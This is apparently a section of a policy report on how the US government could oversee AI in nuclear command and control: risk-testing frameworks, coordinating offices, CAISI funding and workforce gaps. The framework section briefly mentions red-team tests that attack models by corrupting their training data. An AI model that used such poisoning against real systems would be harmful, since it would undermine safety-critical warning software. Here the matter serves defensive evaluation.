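| A joint risk framework for AI in NC3 | Military services and their programme managers | No estimate; mainly staff time and secure testing | Testers have no agreed way to judge software such as a missile-warning classifier |
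| A lead official or standing committee at the NSC | The Pentagon and State, which now handle these questions separately | A few salaries | No one has to put these questions on the agenda |
| Money and legal standing for CAISI and the Bureau of Emerging Threats | The White House and the two department heads, who could no longer close them at will | $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI; no figure for the bureau | Both offices are small and easy to abolish |
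| A separate arms control agency | Mainly the State Department | A director, staff and secure offices, plus a new statute | No senior official has arms control as a sole duty |
| Training and hiring | Nobody | Modest for courses, higher for salaries | Very few people know both fields |

### A common test for AI in nuclear command

The most detailed plan for NC3 is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a fellow in a part-time policy programme. Five bodies would write the framework: the Pentagon's offices for policy and for nuclear deterrence, STRATCOM, NNSA, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the military's more experimental research. STRATCOM and the Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it to particular systems.

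They would run three kinds of test. One measures how often a model confidently makes things up, using data similar to what it would handle in service, some of it secret. Another checks whether real operators rely on the software too much when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, testers attack the model and its operators with known techniques, such as corrupting the training data. The memo calls for stricter oversight of warning software than of a model that predicts how warheads age, where the main danger is a leak of design secrets.

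The test with tired operators is the most valuable of the three, because it would show how experienced staff respond to bad advice from a machine, which the published war games and experiments don't. The test for made-up answers is less relevant to missile warning, because a warning classifier is more likely to mistake a fire for a rocket than to invent a fact, as a chatbot might.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, gives a better list that adds false alarms and "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. It also calls for "firebreaks", so that a tool approved for maintenance would need a new review before anyone used it for warning. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the officials who wrote the framework would still have to decide how many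 false alarms are acceptable.

The two offices that would apply the framework don't have the power that the memo assumes. The AI office has no clear veto over nuclear software, and the services can ignore STRATCOM's advice on their own programmes. The framework would be a guidance document, so a Space Force manager could still buy the classifier after a bad result. The secretary of war could prevent this by requiring a pass for approval, but the services would probably resist because they would lose some control over their schedules.

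The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. But missile-warning software is the NC3 council's responsibility, and both offices report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who already sits on the Nuclear Weapons Council. Adding that under secretary to the NC3 council would be more useful. The law already allows the secretary to do this, and it would cost almost nothing. But the current under secretary, Emil Michael, is also responsible for getting the military to adopt AI quickly, so he shouldn't be the only person asking whether a system is safe.

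### A lead official at the National Security Council

The White House could appoint one member of the NSC staff to handle questions about AI and nuclear weapons, or set up a standing committee under the council's arms control and technology staff. It could do either without Congress. Under either arrangement, the Pentagon would have to explain some of its choices about NC3 to outsiders earlier than it does now, and the State Department would have less freedom to decide which of its bureaus took the lead.

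A lead official would be most useful when one department's decision damages another's work. Before Donald Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, such an official could have warned him that NNSA was testing the company's models for nuclear knowledge. The official could now press for an answer on who will staff the US side of the AI incident channel with China. But a lead official would have to borrow experts from the departments, could not ensure that a president read a warning, and might lose the job when the administration changed.

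The Super Intelligence Force already does some of this coordination for AI in general. Trump assigned it to work on "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government", according to Mint. Hindustan Times lists Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state and Soviet specialist, among its outside participants, so the Force can at least consult someone who knows nuclear diplomacy. It could recommend a nuclear lead in its report, due in February. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and an NSC appointment would have the same weakness.

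A lead official could instead hold posts with authority in both fields. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with Joe Biden's former special adviser on AI, discusses the need for a "Rickover of AI". Admiral Hyman Rickover built the nuclear-powered navy while holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which let him give orders in both. His successors still hold two posts, for eight-year terms.

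The interview was about getting AI into military use faster, but the arrangement could also help with certification. An official with authority in both STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office could order a test and make sure the nuclear staff used the result. But the Pentagon would have to find someone qualified for both jobs, and Rickover's success owed a lot to his personal qualities.

### What the National Cyber Director has achieved

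The Office of the National Cyber Director is a useful precedent because its job is to coordinate policy on a technology that affects every department. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each had a cybersecurity coordinator in the White House, and the first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2020) said that clearer leadership was urgently needed, and Congress created the office the following year.

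The office's main early product was a national strategy in March 2023, followed by a plan to carry it out. The director's post was vacant for much of that year, which GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) called a challenge. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that the strategy and plan fully covered four of the six features GAO looks for, but didn't explain how to measure results or what the work would cost. The office had called outcome measures unrealistic at that stage, but GAO pointed out that the Treasury already counted ransomware incidents, worth about $886 million in 2021. The office then agreed to develop measures but refused to estimate costs. By August 2025, it had met neither recommendation.

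The office has had more trouble changing what other agencies do. Congress and the Biden White House made it responsible for reducing conflicts between cybersecurity rules. In July 2026, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 regulations from 37 agencies, and 80 of them contained the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. GAO described the progress as limited. It also found that, by April 2026, the office had named no steps to correct gaps in the data on the government's own cyber staff. The office said it depended on the White House budget office and the government's personnel office for that work.

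In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) blames part of the problem on the office's design. He cites an early assessment that Congress gave the director many functions but few powers that the president didn't already have. The director's influence therefore depends on being close to the president. The office has about 85 staff, and its current director, Sean Cairncross, told senators that he had no technical background in the subject.

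In the spring of 2026 the office had influence over AI policy, but its legal position did not protect it from a last-minute reversal. According to press reports that Frazier cites, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pushed for an order on AI and cyber risks because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Trump withdrew a draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected by phone, and neither Bessent nor Cairncross had been warned. Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June, the day Frazier's article appeared, and Cairncross's office had a large part in drafting it.

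GAO's findings are mostly about plans, costs and measures. They don't show that the office was a mistake, because GAO can't tell how much worse cybersecurity would have been without it. A GAO official told Congress that the office was well placed to lead the strategy for protecting networks against future quantum computers, according to Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025). In that case, despite its criticisms, GAO wanted to use an existing coordinator for a new technology instead of creating another one.

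A coordinator for AI and nuclear weapons would also have an easier job than the cyber director, because AI in NC3 involves perhaps a dozen offices, most of them in one department, while cyber rules involve dozens of agencies and thousands of private companies. Still, a coordinator with only the cyber director's powers would probably produce a good strategy but struggle to change a Space Force contract.

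Frazier proposes giving the cyber director firmer authority, including "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy and oversight of cyber spending. His model is the US trade representative, whose office began in 1962 and gained its present powers over the next two decades. Congress could give similar authority to a lead official for AI and nuclear weapons, but the secretary of war would have good reason to object to a White House adviser controlling part of the NC3 budget.

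### More money and legal standing

CAISI has received a total of $30 million since 2024, has no regular annual appropriation and employs 20 to 30 full-time staff, according to the America First Policy Institute. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year and a mandate in law. Under its proposal, CAISI would lend technical staff to other agencies, act as a contact point for AI companies, write standards and monitor foreign competitors. It would also send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional committee leaders.

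That report would give CAISI a regular route to the officials who can act on its findings. To make the route as secure as the one the nuclear laboratory directors have, Congress would also have to forbid anyone from altering the report before it reaches those officials. The institute wants a statute partly because it fears that a future administration would assign CAISI work on diversity. In 2026, however, the Trump White House stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. A well-written statute would protect the centre against both kinds of interference.

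The proposal would help with nuclear questions only indirectly. The institute's examples of national security testing cover chemical, biological and cyber risks. With more money, CAISI could hire people with clearances or pay for NNSA scientists' time. Congress could also require it to refer certain models to NNSA, but none of these changes would affect the software in NC3.

The institute also wants Congress to establish the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats in law, so that a later secretary can't close it, and to give the bureau ways to influence other agencies. Legal status would make recruitment easier, because few experts want to join an office that may not last. It would also make the present division of work harder to change. If Congress gave AI to this bureau by statute and left nuclear weapons with the arms control bureau, it would still be unclear which was responsible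 for AI in nuclear command, unless Congress named one of them.

### A separate agency

A modern version of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999, could also cover AI. It would take staff and negotiating duties from the State Department, and its director could object to Pentagon plans or trade deals made without considering the risk of nuclear war.

The argument for a new agency is that it would be independent, which, according to Schwartz and Wier, the under secretary who inherited the old agency's work never was. But a new agency would have as little influence as the old one on a president who didn't want its advice. It would also spend its first years hiring, moving offices and arguing with the State Department over who does what.

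A new agency would not control the Pentagon's purchases unless Congress also gave it a veto, which the armed services committees would almost certainly resist. Congress could get some of the benefit without creating an agency. In 1975 it began requiring agencies to submit arms control impact statements with their budget requests for certain weapons. If it required a similar statement for software in nuclear command, a named official would have to explain how the software might look to Russia or China.

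### People who know both fields

Pranay Vaddi has admitted that he and many other nuclear specialists can't keep up with AI experts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers don't understand how nuclear forces operate or how leaders decide in a crisis.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, runs the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a course for mid-career nuclear specialists. Its stated aim is to give them direct experience of AI tools and the people who build them. A grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York pays for the course.

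The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) introduces the programme's first group, 26 people chosen from more than 100 applicants. Four work for the Joint Staff. Others come from NNSA, two weapons laboratories and the State Department's risk reduction centre, and at least one member evaluates missile crews. The group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest of the programme includes practical policy exercises. Catherine Murphy of the institute came back convinced that nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need more shared knowledge (Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*).

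The organisers chose well, since many of these people could use what they learned the next day. But nobody on the published list gives STRATCOM, NORAD or the Pentagon's AI office as an employer. A week with engineers can teach someone to ask better questions, but not to certify a warning system. A short course could also do some harm, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much. Watching the software fail would probably be more useful than another demonstration of what it does well.

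Congress required AI training for procurement staff in 2022, but the training has not reached most of them. The America First Policy Institute counts fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. The institute proposes making the training part of the certification that these officials already need. This would help them question contractors' claims, although few will ever buy anything for NC3.

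In an essay published with the roundtable report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons, will have to expand as AI enters nuclear command. One reason he gives is that some people's behaviour has reportedly changed after prolonged chatbot use.

Hiring AI experts and teaching them about nuclear weapons would be harder. Most federal technical staff can't earn more than $195,200 a year, while the institute puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Recruits usually have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The institute suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules. It also suggests a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The reserve would be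 quick to set up, but its members should not test their own employers' models.

Security clearances shrink the pool of experts further. The Energy Department grants its own Q clearance for nuclear weapon design, while the Pentagon mostly uses Top Secret. One department can usually accept the other's background investigation, but an expert still needs separate approval to see each kind of secret. The government restricts details of nuclear command and war plans even more tightly. A clearance normally requires US citizenship, and according to the institute, most of the AI developers' staff are foreign nationals. An expert who could evaluate a warning classifier might therefore wait many months for permission to see its training data, or might not get permission at all.

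### The case for leaving the structure alone

Officials who run nuclear forces could argue that the existing safety rules already cover AI. The rules prohibit outcomes, such as an unauthorised launch, whether the cause is a switch, an ordinary program or a neural network. If a developer can't show that a component meets the standard, the certifiers can reject it without deciding whether it counts as AI. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the country no longer relies on one brave officer refusing to turn a key, because the system is designed so that no one person is in that position. A special regime for AI might even weaken this protection by drawing attention away from badly written conventional software.

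This holds for anything that can arm or launch a weapon. It is much less convincing for missile warning, where the public rules set no minimum accuracy for classifiers, and for intelligence tools that never go through nuclear certification. But extending the rules to this software wouldn't require a new office. STRATCOM, the services and the intelligence agencies could agree on the tests, and the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence could make them compulsory.

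Another objection is that a coordinator would add meetings without adding knowledge. The new office would probably have to hire its experts from NNSA, CAISI or the Pentagon's AI office, which are already short of them. Programme managers would also have to brief one more office before they could fix a fault or replace an old computer. The National Cyber Director's record supports this objection. It is a good reason not to create a large office, but some of the failures in 2026 happened because nobody had the job of telling one department what another was doing. An existing member of the NSC staff could do that job with few extra resources.

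Divided authority can also prevent bad decisions. A warning classifier has to satisfy several offices, and any of them might notice a problem the others missed. A single chief for AI and nuclear weapons could approve it alone, perhaps under pressure to modernise quickly, and a president could replace a cautious chief with a more obliging one. Delay also has some value in itself. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that slow human channels can help calm a nuclear crisis.

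The weakness in this argument is that officials usually use a veto to protect their own interests, and few of these offices have a strong reason to ask how often the classifier is wrong. Congress or the secretary could require one office to ask that question and allow it to block a system, while leaving final approval with the others. This would add a check without creating a chief who could overrule everyone else.

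The last objection is that AI affects every field, and the government can't create an office for each. If nuclear weapons get one, the people responsible for biology, banking and the power grid can reasonably ask for their own, and all of them will compete for the same engineers. McGuire made a similar point about AI-generated misinformation, telling ChinaTalk that everyone wants to apply it to their "pet issue" and that he saw few fundamentally different applications in the nuclear field. The roundtable's participants also warned against treating AI and nuclear weapons as a single problem. They identified eight uses of AI, from weapons research to directing forces, and an office with experts on simulating warheads might know little about missile warning.

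The Federation of American Scientists advises against assuming that general methods for checking AI will work in nuclear systems, because nuclear weapons are so unusual. But the government doesn't need a new agency just because nuclear systems need their own tests. Doctors and airline engineers also test software differently, and the government handles both through the regulators it already had. This is a convincing argument against a new office for AI and nuclear weapons, provided that the existing offices write the tests.
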